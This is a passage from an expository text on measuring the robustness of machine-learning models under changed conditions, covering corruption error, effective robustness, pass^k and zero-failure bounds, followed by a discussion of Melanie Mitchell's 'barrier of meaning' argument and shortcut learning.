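ResNet-50 also made fewer mistakes on undamaged images, 23.9% against AlexNet's 43.5%. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also calculated a relative corruption error, which first subtracts each model's error on undamaged images from its error on damaged ones. The two measures can give different results. In an invented example, damage raises an old model's error from 40% to 80% and a new model's from 20% to 62%. The new model's corruption error is 62/80, or 78%, but its relative corruption error is 42/40, or 105%. It makes fewer mistakes than the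 old model on damaged images, but damage raises its error slightly more. Hendrycks and Dietterich found a similar pattern in real networks. From AlexNet to the ResNet models, the corruption error fell considerably, while the relative corruption error barely changed and may have risen.

They also made short sequences of more than 30 frames in which a picture changes very slightly from one frame to the next, for example by tilting, and counted how often the model's answer changed. This count doesn't require correct labels, so it would be easy to repeat on new pictures. A low count alone doesn't show that a model works well, because a model that calls every picture a toucan never changes its answer.

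Artificial damage may not resemble the changes that occur in use, which is its main weakness as a test. Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. Resistance to artificial damage had a correlation of only 0.24 with better-than-expected performance on the new ImageNet test set, and resistance to deliberate attacks had a correlation of −0.05. Developers can also train a model on the same kinds of damage used in the test, so Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to. The method is more useful for isolating one cause, such as blur, than for measuring overall robustness.

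For language models, the equivalent is to reword a question without changing its answer, or to change the numbers in a mathematics problem and calculate the new answer. The researcher should compare the answers question by question. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 questions right in the original wording and 84 after rewording. The gap is 6 points, but the model may have lost 11 correct answers and gained 5, in which case the rewording changed the result on 16 questions.

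Changing the numbers or wording of a test question can change its difficulty. New numbers can make the arithmetic harder, and new wording can introduce ambiguity, so someone has to check that people find the original and changed questions equally difficult. If the original questions were in the model's training data, a lower score on the changed ones may show that the model had memorised the answers, not that the new wording caused the errors.

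### Why a small gap can flatter a weak model

A model can have a small robustness gap because it performed badly to begin with. Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS*, show this with programs that predict where a vehicle will go next. They took about 45,000 recorded traffic scenes from a public Waymo data set, rated each by how much danger other traffic posed to the vehicle, and set aside the most dangerous 15% for testing. Each program proposes six possible paths, and its error is the distance between the vehicle's true final position and the closest of the six predicted final positions.

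| Model | Error in familiar scenes | Error in riskier scenes | Increase in percent | Increase in metres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive predictor | 10.96 m | 11.29 m | 3.0% | 0.33 m |
| Wayformer | 2.11 m | 2.36 m | 11.5% | 0.24 m |

The naive predictor uses only the car's own earlier movement, without a map or any information about other road users. If the loss in accuracy is measured in percent, it looks almost four times as robust as Wayformer, a much larger model that uses both. Yet its predictions are wrong by about 11 metres in either kind of scene, and Wayformer loses less accuracy when the loss is measured in metres. Both calculations are correct, so reporting only one can make either model look more robust, depending on which is reported.

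In another test, Navarro and colleagues held out unusual road layouts, which turned out to be mostly long, straight roads. Wayformer's error rose by 8.0%, but the error of the naive predictor, the weakest model, fell by 4.6%. The naive predictor uses only the car's past motion, so it probably does best where the road doesn't turn.

Navarro and colleagues therefore give each model two scores. For quality, they divide the naive predictor's error by the model's error, so a model that scores 3 has about a third of the naive predictor's error. For stability, they also train and test the model on a random split of the data, then divide its error there by its error in the test with changed conditions. Both scores combine results from familiar and new scenes and average over five measures of error. Across the three tests in the collection, the ranking by quality was almost the reverse of the ranking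 by stability.

Two scores are better than one, but they can still mislead. The stability score also counts the easier scenes that were left when the riskiest were removed from the training data. Wayformer's error on those easier scenes was 2.11 metres, compared with 2.31 metres on the random split. This helps explain why its stability on the riskier scenes was 1.03, which would otherwise suggest that the change had improved it. The average over five measures also hides a weakness on one of them. Wayformer's predicted paths came within 25 centimetres of another road user more often than the naive predictor's did. Navarro and colleagues trained each model only once per test, so small differences may be due to chance in training.

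### Effective robustness

Taori and colleagues use two image models to illustrate the same problem. One falls from 80% accuracy on the standard test to 75% under changed conditions, and the other falls from 90% to 76%. The second is more accurate on both tests but loses 14 points instead of 5. To judge robustness separately from accuracy, they ask whether a model does better under changed conditions than expected from its standard accuracy.

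They first plotted the two accuracies of 78 models that developers had trained on ImageNet without any special measures for robustness, and fitted a trend. Let β(x) be the accuracy under changed conditions that the trend predicts for a model with standard accuracy x. The effective robustness of a model is then

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)).

A model on the trend has an effective robustness of zero, and a model above it has a positive value.

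An ordinary straight line is a poor description of the trend, because accuracy cannot exceed 100%. Going from 50% to 55% removes a tenth of a model's errors, while going from 94% to 99% removes five sixths of them. Taori and colleagues therefore fit the line on the logit scale,

logit(p) = ln[p / (1 − p)],

which is the logarithm of the odds of a right answer. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 2.2 and 99% becomes 4.6, so the scale stretches out the crowded region near 100%. The trend takes the form

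logit(β(x)) = a × logit(x) + b.

In this invented example, a is 1 and b is −0.81, so the change in conditions divides an ordinary model's odds of being correct by 2.25. Models A and B both have a standard accuracy of 90%, or odds of 9 to 1. The trend predicts odds of 4 to 1 for both, or 80% accuracy, under the changed conditions.

| Model | Standard accuracy | Accuracy predicted by the trend | Accuracy under changed conditions | Gap | Effective robustness |
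|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 80% | 80% | 10 points | 0 |
| B | 90% | 80% | 85% | 5 points | +5 points |
| C | 80% | 64% | 70% | 10 points | +6 points |

Model A loses as much accuracy as an ordinary model with the same initial accuracy would, and B loses less than its ordinary counterpart. Model C has the same gap as A, but an ordinary model with C's initial accuracy of 80% would have lost 16 points, so C has the highest effective robustness of the three. However, C also gives the fewest right answers under changed conditions, and someone choosing among the three should choose B.

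For this reason, Taori and colleagues also compare each model that has had special training with the same model without it. They call the difference in accuracy under changed conditions relative robustness. Models trained to resist deliberate attacks show why both figures are necessary. In a test on the worst frame of short video clips, their effective robustness averaged +6.7 points, which put them well above the trend, but their relative robustness was −8.5 points, which means they were less accurate than they would have been with ordinary training.

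Most of the special measures Taori and colleagues tested gave little or no effective robustness to natural changes. Some models trained on far more data did one or two points better on the new ImageNet test set, though one trained on 300 million images did not.

### Accuracy on the line

Effective robustness makes sense only if ordinary models follow a trend. Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models to find out when they do, and the pattern they found is known as "accuracy on the line". They used the probit scale, which stretches accuracies much as the logit does but is based on the bell curve. On the new ImageNet test set, a straight line accounted for 99.6% of the variation between models. On satellite images it accounted for 98.4%, even though the test images were at least three years newer than the training images and the score was for the region where a model did worst. Simple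 methods that predate large neural networks lay on the same lines as modern ones. Training for longer, adjusting a model's settings or adding more data of the same kind moved a model along the line but not off it.

Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how such a line could arise. Suppose each AI model has a single level of skill s and each image a difficulty t, and the chance of a right answer is Φ(s − t), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If the difficulties in a test set themselves follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², then

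accuracy = Φ[(s − μ) / √(σ² + 1)].

The probit scale undoes Φ and leaves only the expression in the square brackets, which rises linearly with s for any test set. The results of many models on two test sets must therefore also lie on a straight line when plotted against each other. If the new images are harder on average but no more varied, every model drops by the same distance on this scale. A model above the line then has some advantage under the new conditions that a single skill level cannot describe. Recht and colleagues do not claim that this is the true explanation.

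In several known cases, models' accuracy under changed conditions does not follow a straight line when plotted against their standard accuracy. There was no such line at the new hospital in the breast cancer data. When Miller and colleagues added random noise to CIFAR-10 images, a line accounted for only 44% of the variation, compared with 93% when the noise had the same statistical pattern as the images. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, show that errors in the training data, together with irrelevant features, can reverse the relation, so that models with higher standard accuracy do worse under changed conditions.

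When a test set consists of one model's mistakes, accuracy on it also doesn't rise linearly with accuracy on the standard test. ImageNet-A contains only photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong. Taori and colleagues found that models weaker than ResNet-50 did hardly better than chance on it, while among stronger models each extra point on ImageNet came with at least 8 more points on ImageNet-A. Such a test exaggerates both the weakness of the model that researchers used to select the images and the progress of later models.

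The trend also depends on which models are included. On the wildlife photographs, models that were first trained on ImageNet followed a different line from models trained only on wildlife, so the same model could have positive or negative effective robustness depending on the comparison group. Effective robustness is harder to measure for models trained on vast collections from the internet, such as CLIP, because their training data may already include the supposedly new conditions. Miller and colleagues studied image models from 2021 and earlier, and their trend may not hold for language models or agents.

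### Repeated attempts

Two agents with the same average score can differ in consistency, like the agents in the earlier example that completed 80% of their tasks. Yao, Shinn and colleagues therefore introduced pass^k in *τ-bench* (2024), the share of tasks that an agent completes in all of k attempts. Their benchmark consists of customer service tasks. A language model plays the customer, and a program checks whether the agent left the company's database in the right state.

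If attempts are independent and an agent completes a given task with probability p, it completes that task k times in a row with probability pᵏ. The average of pᵏ over all tasks is pass^k. Consider two invented agents that both complete 90% of tasks on average. One has a 90% chance on every task, so

pass^8 = 0.9⁸ = 43%.

The other always completes half of the tasks and has an 80% chance on each of the rest, so

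pass^8 = ½ × 1⁸ + ½ × 0.8⁸ = 58%.

The two agents have the same average, but the second is more consistent overall, so the average alone does not determine pass^8. The lowest value pass^8 can have is the average raised to the eighth power.

In practice the probabilities are unknown, and a researcher has to estimate them from n attempts at each task, of which c succeed. The estimate for one task is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain only successes:

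C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. With 9 successes in 10 attempts, this gives 9/45, or 20%, for k = 8. The obvious alternative, 0.9⁸, gives 43%, but that method is too optimistic on average because it treats a measured success rate as the true one. The estimate for a single task is still very rough, and only the average over many tasks is useful.

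When Yao and colleagues introduced the measure, GPT-4o completed fewer than half of the tasks on average, and its pass^8 on the online shop tasks was below 25%. Researchers still use the measure, for example in *CAST* (2026), which presents a way to train such agents.

An agent with a high pass^k can still be unsafe to use in some situations. If it completes the same 90% of tasks on every attempt and always fails the other 10%, its pass^8 is 90%, the highest possible for its average. The simulated customer in τ-bench may also phrase things differently on each attempt, so some of the inconsistency may come from the customer rather than the agent. To measure robustness as well, a researcher has to repeat the attempts under each new condition.

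### Failures too rare to appear

Sometimes a test produces no failures at all. If a system fails with probability p on each trial and the trials are independent, the probability of seeing no failure in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence, set this probability to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

If a system completes n trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit on its true failure rate is about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. After 300 trials without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. To show that a system fails less than once in 10,000 trials, a tester needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. If one failure occurs, the limit rises to about 4.7/n.

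The trials have to be independent, and often they are not. Suppose an agent completes all 115 of the online shop tasks in τ-bench eight times each. With 920 successes and no failures, the upper limit on its failure rate is 3/920, or about 0.3%. But this limit applies only to those 115 tasks. For other tasks of the same kind, the agent has in effect passed 115 trials, so the limit is about 2.6%, and even that assumes that the 115 tasks are a random sample of what customers ask for.

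The limit also applies only to the conditions in the test. Suppose the road sign model from the earlier example made no mistakes on 1,000 photographs, 950 in clear weather and 50 in snow. The overall limit would be 0.3%, but the limit for snow would be about 6%, because only 50 photographs showed it. The test would set no limit for a camera that took none of the photographs.

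## Mitchell's argument that the systems lack meaning

Melanie Mitchell, who works at the Santa Fe Institute, thinks AI systems have a robustness gap because they lack understanding. She made this argument in a 2018 essay and has since revised it.

### Rota's question and the 2018 essay

The phrase "barrier of meaning" comes from the mathematician and philosopher Gian-Carlo Rota, who wondered in a 1986 memorial article for the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam "whether or when AI will ever crash the barrier of meaning". *The Barrier of Meaning* (Durusau, 2014) reproduces a long passage in which Ulam suggests writing definitions of common words that are explicit enough to program. Ulam takes a key out of his pocket and points out that nobody could tell what it is by looking at it without already knowing how people use keys. Likewise, a man in a passing car is a passenger only because of his role.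 Ulam concludes that people perceive such roles, which depend on context, while a camera registers only objects. He therefore expects machines that see by imitating cameras to fail.

In *Artificial Intelligence Hits the Barrier of Meaning*, Mitchell (2019) says this is still the most important question about AI. She first published the essay in the New York Times in November 2018 and bases it on examples of mistakes that people would not make.

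Mitchell's phone transcribed "The bareheaded man needed a hat" as "The bear headed man needed a hat". Google Translate turned "I put the pig in the pen" into a French sentence with *stylo*, the word for a writing pen. The sound or spelling allows two readings in each case, and a person picks the right one by knowing that a man with nothing on his head may well need a hat and that a pig doesn't fit into a writing pen.

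In other examples, researchers changed something that had no bearing on the right answer. When they pasted a small elephant into the corner of a living-room picture, vision programs misclassified other objects in the room. Programs that played a video game at a superhuman level could no longer play well when researchers changed the background colour or moved the paddle. Adding short, irrelevant passages to a text misled programs that answered questions about it. Mitchell also cites an early version of Hendrycks and Dietterich's work on damaged photographs, and deliberate attacks such as stickers that make a car's vision system mistake a stop sign for a yield sign.

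Spelled out, her argument runs as follows:

1. The programs make mistakes after changes that do not matter to the situation and that hardly affect people.
2. A program that had grasped the situation would cope with such changes, as people do.
3. The programs must therefore get their right answers in some other way, from shallow features of the input that usually accompany the right answer.
4. These features work as long as new inputs resemble the training data. Real situations differ from the training data in ways nobody can list beforehand, so the programs will fail unexpectedly.
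5. People handle new situations by adapting concepts they already have. Machines will need a similar ability, and bigger networks and more data are unlikely to provide it.

Mitchell relies only on a comparison with people to support the claim that understanding would protect a program from irrelevant changes. Much of the later criticism concerns that comparison.

The claim about shallow features has more direct support. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) describes a benchmark on which a program reads a short argument and chooses which of two statements is consistent with it. One argument is that felons should be allowed to vote, because a person who stole a car at 17 should not lose full citizenship for life. The program has to choose between "Grand theft auto is a felony" and "Grand theft auto is not a felony". BERT, an early language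 model, did almost as well as people. Researchers then noticed that words such as "not" helped predict the correct statement. When they altered the data so that these words no longer helped, BERT's accuracy fell to roughly the level of guessing. A drop that large suggests that BERT had hardly any ability to follow the arguments in the first place, whereas a small drop could have meant that the new items were harder.

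### What understanding consists of

*On Crashing the Barrier of Meaning in AI* (Mitchell, 2020) summarises a three-day workshop that Mitchell organised with Barbara Grosz and Dawn Song at the Santa Fe Institute in October 2018. Thirty researchers attended, from fields including AI, psychology, animal behaviour and philosophy. They listed what they called correlates of understanding, which are abilities that accompany it in people and other animals, but they did not define understanding itself.

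One is core knowledge, which people and animals are born with or develop very early. It includes a sense of how objects behave, the concepts of object, event and cause, and, in people, a basic grasp of what others want and know. A driver who sees half a road sign above a snowdrift assumes the other half is still there. A program trained on whole signs has to learn this from examples, and may not learn it at all.

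Another is abstraction, along with the ability to draw analogies between old and new situations. A workshop participant proposed a test of whether a machine understands "jump". The machine should jump on command, point out who else is jumping, act out a jump with two fingers, and jump without hitting the ceiling or landing on anyone. No single task would be enough, since a program could learn each one separately.

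Mitchell holds that people understand through analogy, by mapping something they already know onto something new. As a student she worked with Douglas Hofstadter on Copycat, a program that solved letter puzzles such as "if *abc* changes to *abd*, what does *pqrs* change to?" In a 2021 interview with Quanta Magazine, *The Computer Scientist Training AI to Think With Analogies*, she said that a network trained on millions of pictures of bridges could probably recognise a new bridge over a river but would never get from there to the idea of bridging the gender gap.

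The workshop participants also listed causal models, which represent what causes what in a situation. Without one, a system can rely on poor predictors, as the first Epic Sepsis Model did when it used antibiotic orders. Anyone who knows why doctors order antibiotics would see that an order gives no early warning of sepsis.

Metacognition is the ability to model one's own thinking. It lets a person notice when they lack the information to answer and work out where to get it. The quality threshold in the Thai eye clinics provided a small part of this ability, for one kind of doubt that the developers had foreseen.

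The participants did not agree on whether understanding requires a body. Supporters of the idea pointed out that infants begin to understand other people's goals only once they can reach for objects themselves, and that people talk about social life in physical terms, as in a "warm" greeting. A body alone is not enough, since robot vacuum cleaners have bodies but lack understanding. In 2021 Mitchell told Quanta Magazine of her intuition that machines would need some kind of body to make humanlike analogies, because people learn how things are related in space by moving around among them.

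### Interpolation and new situations

The workshop participants also questioned how the field frames learning. Mitchell writes that a program can do well on a test that meets the i.i.d. assumption just by interpolating, which means fitting a function to the training examples and reading off values between them. People and most other animals also extrapolate, adapting what they have learned to new kinds of situations.

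An invented example shows the difference. Suppose a car braking hard from a speed of v kilometres per hour needs v²/200 metres to stop. A program that knows the distances only for 30 km/h (4.5 metres) and 60 km/h (18 metres) draws a straight line between them:

distance = 0.45 × v − 9.

Between 30 and 60 km/h the line is never wrong by more than 1.1 metres, so the program does well on any test from that range. At 120 km/h it predicts 45 metres, but the car needs 72 metres to stop. A person who knows that brakes have to remove the car's kinetic energy, and that this energy grows with the square of the speed, would get close to 72 metres without having measured a stop at that speed.

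However, a program that fitted a curve proportional to v² would also get 72 metres without using any knowledge of energy, because its designer had chosen the right kind of curve. Extrapolating always requires an assumption about how new cases relate to old ones, and causal knowledge is one source of good assumptions. Mitchell's list of correlates can be read as a list of the assumptions that people bring to new situations.

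Human learning also departs from the i.i.d. pattern. Mothers talking to babies exaggerate sounds near the boundary between two speech sounds. Babies seem to pay more attention to these borderline cases than to ordinary speech, and to generalise readily from them. Researchers usually train a machine-learning system on one narrow problem and discard it after the experiment, so nothing pushes it to form concepts it could use elsewhere.

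The argument so far concerns what i.i.d. training requires of a program. A program may still learn more than the test requires, just as a student who has to memorise dates may also come to understand why events happened. To show that programs learn only the minimum, Mitchell has to point to their failures in new situations, so her case depends more on the examples of brittleness than on the theory of learning.

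### From narrow programs to "Jagged Intelligence"

Mitchell has changed her position since the 2018 essay because large language models do many kinds of jobs, while the programs she discussed then each did only one. In her essay for The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* (June 2026), she acknowledges that AI systems have earned gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, helped people solve long-standing problems in mathematics and biology, and contributed to better weather forecasts and drug design. She also accepts that text on the scale used for training contains enormous amounts of information about the physical and social world. When Quanta Magazine asked her that summer what had surprised her most, she said that she "never would've dreamed" that training on huge amounts of human-made text and images could lead this far (*Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?*,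 2026).

These concessions weaken Mitchell's 2018 advice to step back from ever bigger networks and data collections more than they weaken the rest of her argument. Much of the progress since then came from systems built with bigger networks and more data. Her diagnosis could still be right if these larger systems get their results without humanlike concepts.

Mitchell maintains that the systems lack meaning, because their strange failures have not gone away. Systems that surpass people on advanced mathematics sometimes fail at elementary-school problems. They answer a question in one wording and struggle with it in another, and they summarise books that don't exist as confidently as real ones. One of her examples is a word problem about a boy who picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The smaller kiwis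 still count, so the answer is 190. Researchers at Apple found that such irrelevant details made all the models they tested do substantially worse.

Mitchell writes in The Yale Review that skill at one task often predicts skill at similar tasks in people, but not in AI systems. The word "jagged" refers to this unevenness. She attributes the difference to how the systems learn. People seek out information, intervene in the world and care about the results, whereas a language model learns by predicting the next word and has no body or wishes of its own. She concludes that any models of the world these systems may have are not like ours.

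Recht and colleagues' simple model makes the idea of jaggedness more precise by giving each AI system one level of skill and each test item one level of difficulty. If a system solved half of a set of olympiad problems, and school problems were three units easier on the model's scale, it would solve Φ(3), or 99.9%, of the school problems. If difficulty means difficulty for people, a system that missed many more than one in a thousand would not fit the model. But the poor fit might only mean that the problems that are difficult for AI systems differ from those that are difficult for people. The image models in the last section ranked almost identically on old and new photographs, so a set of AI systems can behave in a very regular way without having human strengths and weaknesses.

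Language models have also made it harder to say what counts as a new situation. Mitchell once said that AI systems could not transfer their brilliance to any domain other than the one they had trained on. Reminded of this in an interview with Quanta Magazine, she replied that she no longer knows how to talk about transfer "when something's been trained on everything", especially in mathematics. In 2018 it was easy to see that a shifted paddle was new to a game-playing program, but outsiders usually cannot tell whether a problem is new to a language model because they don't know what was in its training data.

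### Abilities that come apart

Mitchell's claim about uneven skills can be tested even so, by checking whether abilities that go together in people also go together in a model. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, set out the logic. An interpretation of a concept is a function f that marks every possible example or definition as valid or invalid, and f* is the correct one. People misunderstand concepts in only a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks that the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables instead of seven will get every haiku wrong in the same way. A short test can therefore rule out all the human misunderstandings. Let F be the set of interpretations that people actually have, including the correct one. A set of questions S is a keystone if, for every f in F,

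f(x) = f*(x) for all x in S implies f = f*,

and if no smaller set would do. An exam made of such questions works for people. For a language model it may not, because the model may have an interpretation outside F, which agrees with f* on the exam and differs from it elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages.

They asked seven models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as "slant rhyme" and "sunk cost fallacy". The models gave a correct definition 94.2% of the time. The team then looked at how they used the concepts they had defined correctly:

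| Task | Potemkin rate | Share of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether an example fits the concept | 0.55 | about 28% |
| Produce an example under given constraints | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit an example so that it fits or no longer fits | 0.40 | 40% |

The first task has only two possible answers, so guessing would give 50% errors. The team doubled the error rate for this task so that 1 would mean guessing. The rate of 0.55 therefore represents fewer errors than the 0.40 below it.

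This is better evidence for Mitchell's argument than a list of odd mistakes, because it covers many concepts and compares each model with itself. But it depends on the assumption that people who can define a concept can use it, and some students recite a definition and then misapply it. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may be more consistent.

Mitchell has seen something similar in unpublished or recent work with colleagues. She told Quanta Magazine that chatbots can write a coherent short story and then fail in odd ways when asked questions about it. She suggested that deep understanding may simply mean understanding along many such dimensions at once.

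### An ill-defined word and a possible circle

Nobody at the 2018 workshop could say exactly what understanding is, and Mitchell calls it "ill-defined" in her report. She borrows Marvin Minsky's term "suitcase word" for a word packed with many different meanings. One participant thought that anyone who believes understanding is a single, general process should have to show it with evidence from the human brain and mind. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) points out that Mitchell and Krakauer's survey offers no definition of its own, and proposes to assess understanding through a system's answers to questions and its explanations.

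Mitchell replies that sciences often work with central concepts before they can define them. Biologists used "gene" and physicists used "force" long before they had fully worked out either. The comparison is fair up to a point, but "understanding" needs to support predictions as "gene" did. Early geneticists could use the idea of a gene to predict how many pea plants would have white flowers, even though they could not say what a gene was made of. By 2026 Mitchell herself doubted that there is any single notion of real understanding, and mentioned a philosopher who distinguishes 25 types.

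The lack of a definition also makes the argument more likely to be circular. Mitchell and Krakauer call brittleness a key indicator that AI systems lack understanding, and in the 2021 interview Mitchell said that a lack of understanding is "what ultimately causes the brittleness problem". If brittleness is the only evidence that understanding is missing, then the missing understanding doesn't explain the brittleness, just as saying that a drug has a power to cause sleep doesn't explain why it makes people sleepy.

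Inferring a cause from its effect is not circular in itself. A doctor may infer an infection from a fever and then explain the fever by the infection. This works because the doctor can also check for the infection with a blood test, and because an infection has other effects besides fever. Mitchell likewise needs evidence that the systems lack meaning, apart from the failures that this lack is supposed to explain.

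Mitchell can point to definitions and stories that a model produces but cannot use. These are a different kind of evidence from errors on altered photographs, but a critic could still count them as brittleness. The way a system learned is evidence that doesn't depend on its errors. A language model has no body and was trained by predicting words, but this supports Mitchell only if understanding cannot arise from such training, which the other side denies. Her control experiments address the problem more directly, since they are designed to show whether a right answer comes from the intended concept.

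The best independent evidence would come from inside the system. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) defines a model as understanding something when it has sound internal mechanisms for the task, uses them reliably in the right cases, and lets them determine its output. With this definition, researchers could look for understanding before they see any failure and then predict which inputs will cause errors, so the argument would no longer be circular. Mitchell hopes for progress in this research, known as mechanistic interpretability, but told Quanta Magazine that she doesn't think anyone has yet figured out how to do it the right way.

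Queloz and Beckmann's view also weakens the inference from errors to a lack of understanding. They compare a language model to a jury in which many people of uneven ability leave notes for one another and must return one verdict. A model may contain a sound procedure for a problem and still answer wrongly because other mechanisms outweigh it. In that case the error shows poor coordination inside the model, and a developer might fix it without teaching the model any new concept. Sometimes several crude mechanisms together produce a right answer. Both cases are rarer in people, whose abilities usually occur together, so judging understanding from a few answers works better for people than for machines.

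### Reliability without humanlike understanding

AI systems may be reliable even if they don't understand as people do. A pocket calculator understands nothing, yet it is more reliable at arithmetic than an accountant. The second version of the Epic Sepsis Model was more accurate than the first but presumably understands sepsis no better, so a lack of understanding cannot explain the difference. Understanding also doesn't guarantee good results, since the retina specialists in Thailand missed more cases of sight-threatening disease than the AI system did.

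Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, object to using human abilities as the standard at all. They define general intelligence as the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments, and argue that no single scale can rank all the ways of doing so. People have weaknesses too, including a very small working memory and slow arithmetic, and a dolphin might be baffled that we can't communicate by echolocation. An AI system will have its own strengths and weaknesses, so even an outstanding one will sometimes fail at tasks that look easy to us. These failures alone don't prove that it lacks general intelligence.

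Their argument is about intelligence rather than safe performance in a particular job. A system could be intelligent in their sense and still misread a stop sign. They also conclude that an excellent result on one kind of test, such as an IQ test, is weak evidence of other abilities, and Mitchell would welcome that conclusion.

Mitchell and Krakauer present the opposing side more fully than Mitchell did in 2018. Some researchers hold that meaning comes from the role a concept plays in relation to other concepts, which a model could learn from text. Others point out that performance improves as models and data grow, and expect understanding to follow. Critics answer that a model trained on text learns only the form of language, and can use the word "tickle" without ever having felt a tickle. They add that people readily attribute understanding to anything that talks fluently, as users of the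 simple chatbot Eliza did in the 1960s. In a 2022 survey of 480 language researchers, 51% agreed that a model trained only on text could in principle understand language in some non-trivial sense, and 49% disagreed.

Mitchell and Krakauer then raise the possibility that a large enough system of correlations could do everything that human understanding does, or even things people cannot do. Neither camp had taken this possibility very seriously. They ask whether it would still make sense to call the correlations in such a system spurious. They suggest that the success of AlphaZero, which plays chess, and AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, might count as a new, nonhuman form of understanding. They expect such systems to do best on problems with vast amounts of recorded knowledge, and people to do best where knowledge is scarce and causes are clear.

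This claim is more modest and easier to defend than the one in Mitchell's 2018 essay, which linked trustworthy AI in general to human cognitive abilities. A calculator is reliable because its inputs never leave a known range. Causal knowledge should matter most when inputs can fall outside that range, as they can for a car in a city or a doctor with an unusual patient.

Mitchell can also reply that strange errors require more checking than familiar ones, even at the same error rate. An employer who sees that a new accountant can prepare a complicated tax return doesn't have to check whether she can add. The employer can't make that inference about an AI system and has to test each skill separately. The reply is strongest when the errors also vary with the wording of the task, because the employer then can't just learn which tasks not to give the system.

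### What the argument predicts

All four explanations of robustness gaps predict that systems will sometimes fail when conditions change, so another odd mistake doesn't favour Mitchell's. She needs cases where the explanations make different predictions.

Mitchell's argument implies that when accidental patterns are removed from the training data, a model will often learn another shallow feature, because it has no concept to rely on instead. If the patterns themselves were the problem, removing them should lead the model to learn the intended ones. In the 2021 interview, she described such a cycle with analogy puzzles. One team published a data set and a network that did well on it. Another team found statistical quirks that the network could exploit and published a new data set, on which the same thing happened. A long series of such rounds would support her argument, though a few could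 be bad luck.

If broader data and larger models are enough, models should become more consistent as they grow. A model that can explain a concept should also be able to recognise examples of it, and rewording a question should affect its answers less and less. Mitchell expects average scores to rise while models continue to show some abilities without the related ones that people would also have. She would be wrong if a system trained only on more data, without a body or built-in core knowledge, became about as consistent as people across definitions, examples and new wordings. Ilya Sutskever, who argues that predicting text well requires a model of the world, has reason to expect such a system.

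If Mitchell is right, better tests would reveal concepts that the systems lack. The systems would fail mostly where a person would rely on cause and effect, other people's intentions or an analogy to something quite different, and less often where many similar examples are enough. If the tests are the problem instead, better ones would give a more accurate picture of systems that may be adequate for their jobs.

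Testing this requires situations that are new to the system, which are hard to find for models trained on most of the internet. Researchers can write new problems after a model's training has ended, but a new problem may closely resemble thousands of old ones. They can also invent a game with unfamiliar rules, teach it to people and models from a few examples, and then change one rule. The result would count strongly against Mitchell only if the models adapted about as well as the people did on many different games.

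## The view that training rewards any pattern that predicts

Many machine-learning researchers explain the failures without appealing to understanding or to Mitchell's barrier of meaning. In their view, models learn accidental patterns because these improve scores in training, and also on the test when its data come from the same collection as the training data.

### Two cues

In this invented example, a program has to tell cows from camels in photographs, half showing cows and half showing camels. The program is meant to use the animal's shape, but some animals are far away or half hidden, so shape gives the right answer only 90% of the time. Most cows stand on grass and most camels on sand, so the background, an accidental cue, gives the right answer 95% of the time.

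A learner that must pick one cue uses the background and scores 95% on the held-out test. In a zoo where both animals are equally likely to stand on grass or sand, it scores 50%, no better than guessing. A learner that used shape would have scored 90% in both places, but a developer who compared the two learners on the held-out test would have chosen the one that used the background.

Allowing the learner to use both cues doesn't help. If the cues err independently, the best rule weights each by the logarithm of its odds of being right:

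background: ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94

shape: ln(0.90/0.10) = 2.20.

Whenever the cues disagree, the background determines the answer because it has the larger weight. The best rule for the held-out test therefore gives the same answers as the background alone.

The result changes if the photographs contain more of the intended information. Suppose the animal's coat is a third independent cue, also right 90% of the time. Shape and coat together have a weight of 4.39, so they outweigh the background when they agree. The best rule now scores 98.1% on the held-out test and 90% in the zoo. An accidental cue is most harmful when the intended cues are weak or hard to extract.

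### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a decision rule that works on test data from the same distribution as the training data but fails when conditions change. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates one with a simple network trained to distinguish stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the positions no longer matched the categories.

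The network could have passed the original test with at least three rules, based on shape, position, or the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). Nothing in the training pictures favours shape, the rule people expect it to use. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that the network could not possibly have inferred the difference from its data.

Which rule a network learns also depends on how easy the rule is to learn, so a network can favour a shortcut that predicts no better than the intended cue. The network's design matters because a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over the picture, could not have used position in this way. The scoring rule used in training matters too. Under the most common one, a network learns little more once it has found a simple predictor. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves, for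 a toy problem, that a standard training algorithm favours a shortcut.

Geirhos and colleagues also describe rats that seemed to navigate a maze by distinguishing subtle colours, which was surprising because rats see colour poorly. The rats were actually smelling the different paints. Psychologists have long had a rule against explaining an animal's behaviour by a higher mental process if a simpler one is enough. Geirhos and colleagues propose the same rule for machines, so that nobody credits a model with a high-level ability when a shortcut would explain its score.

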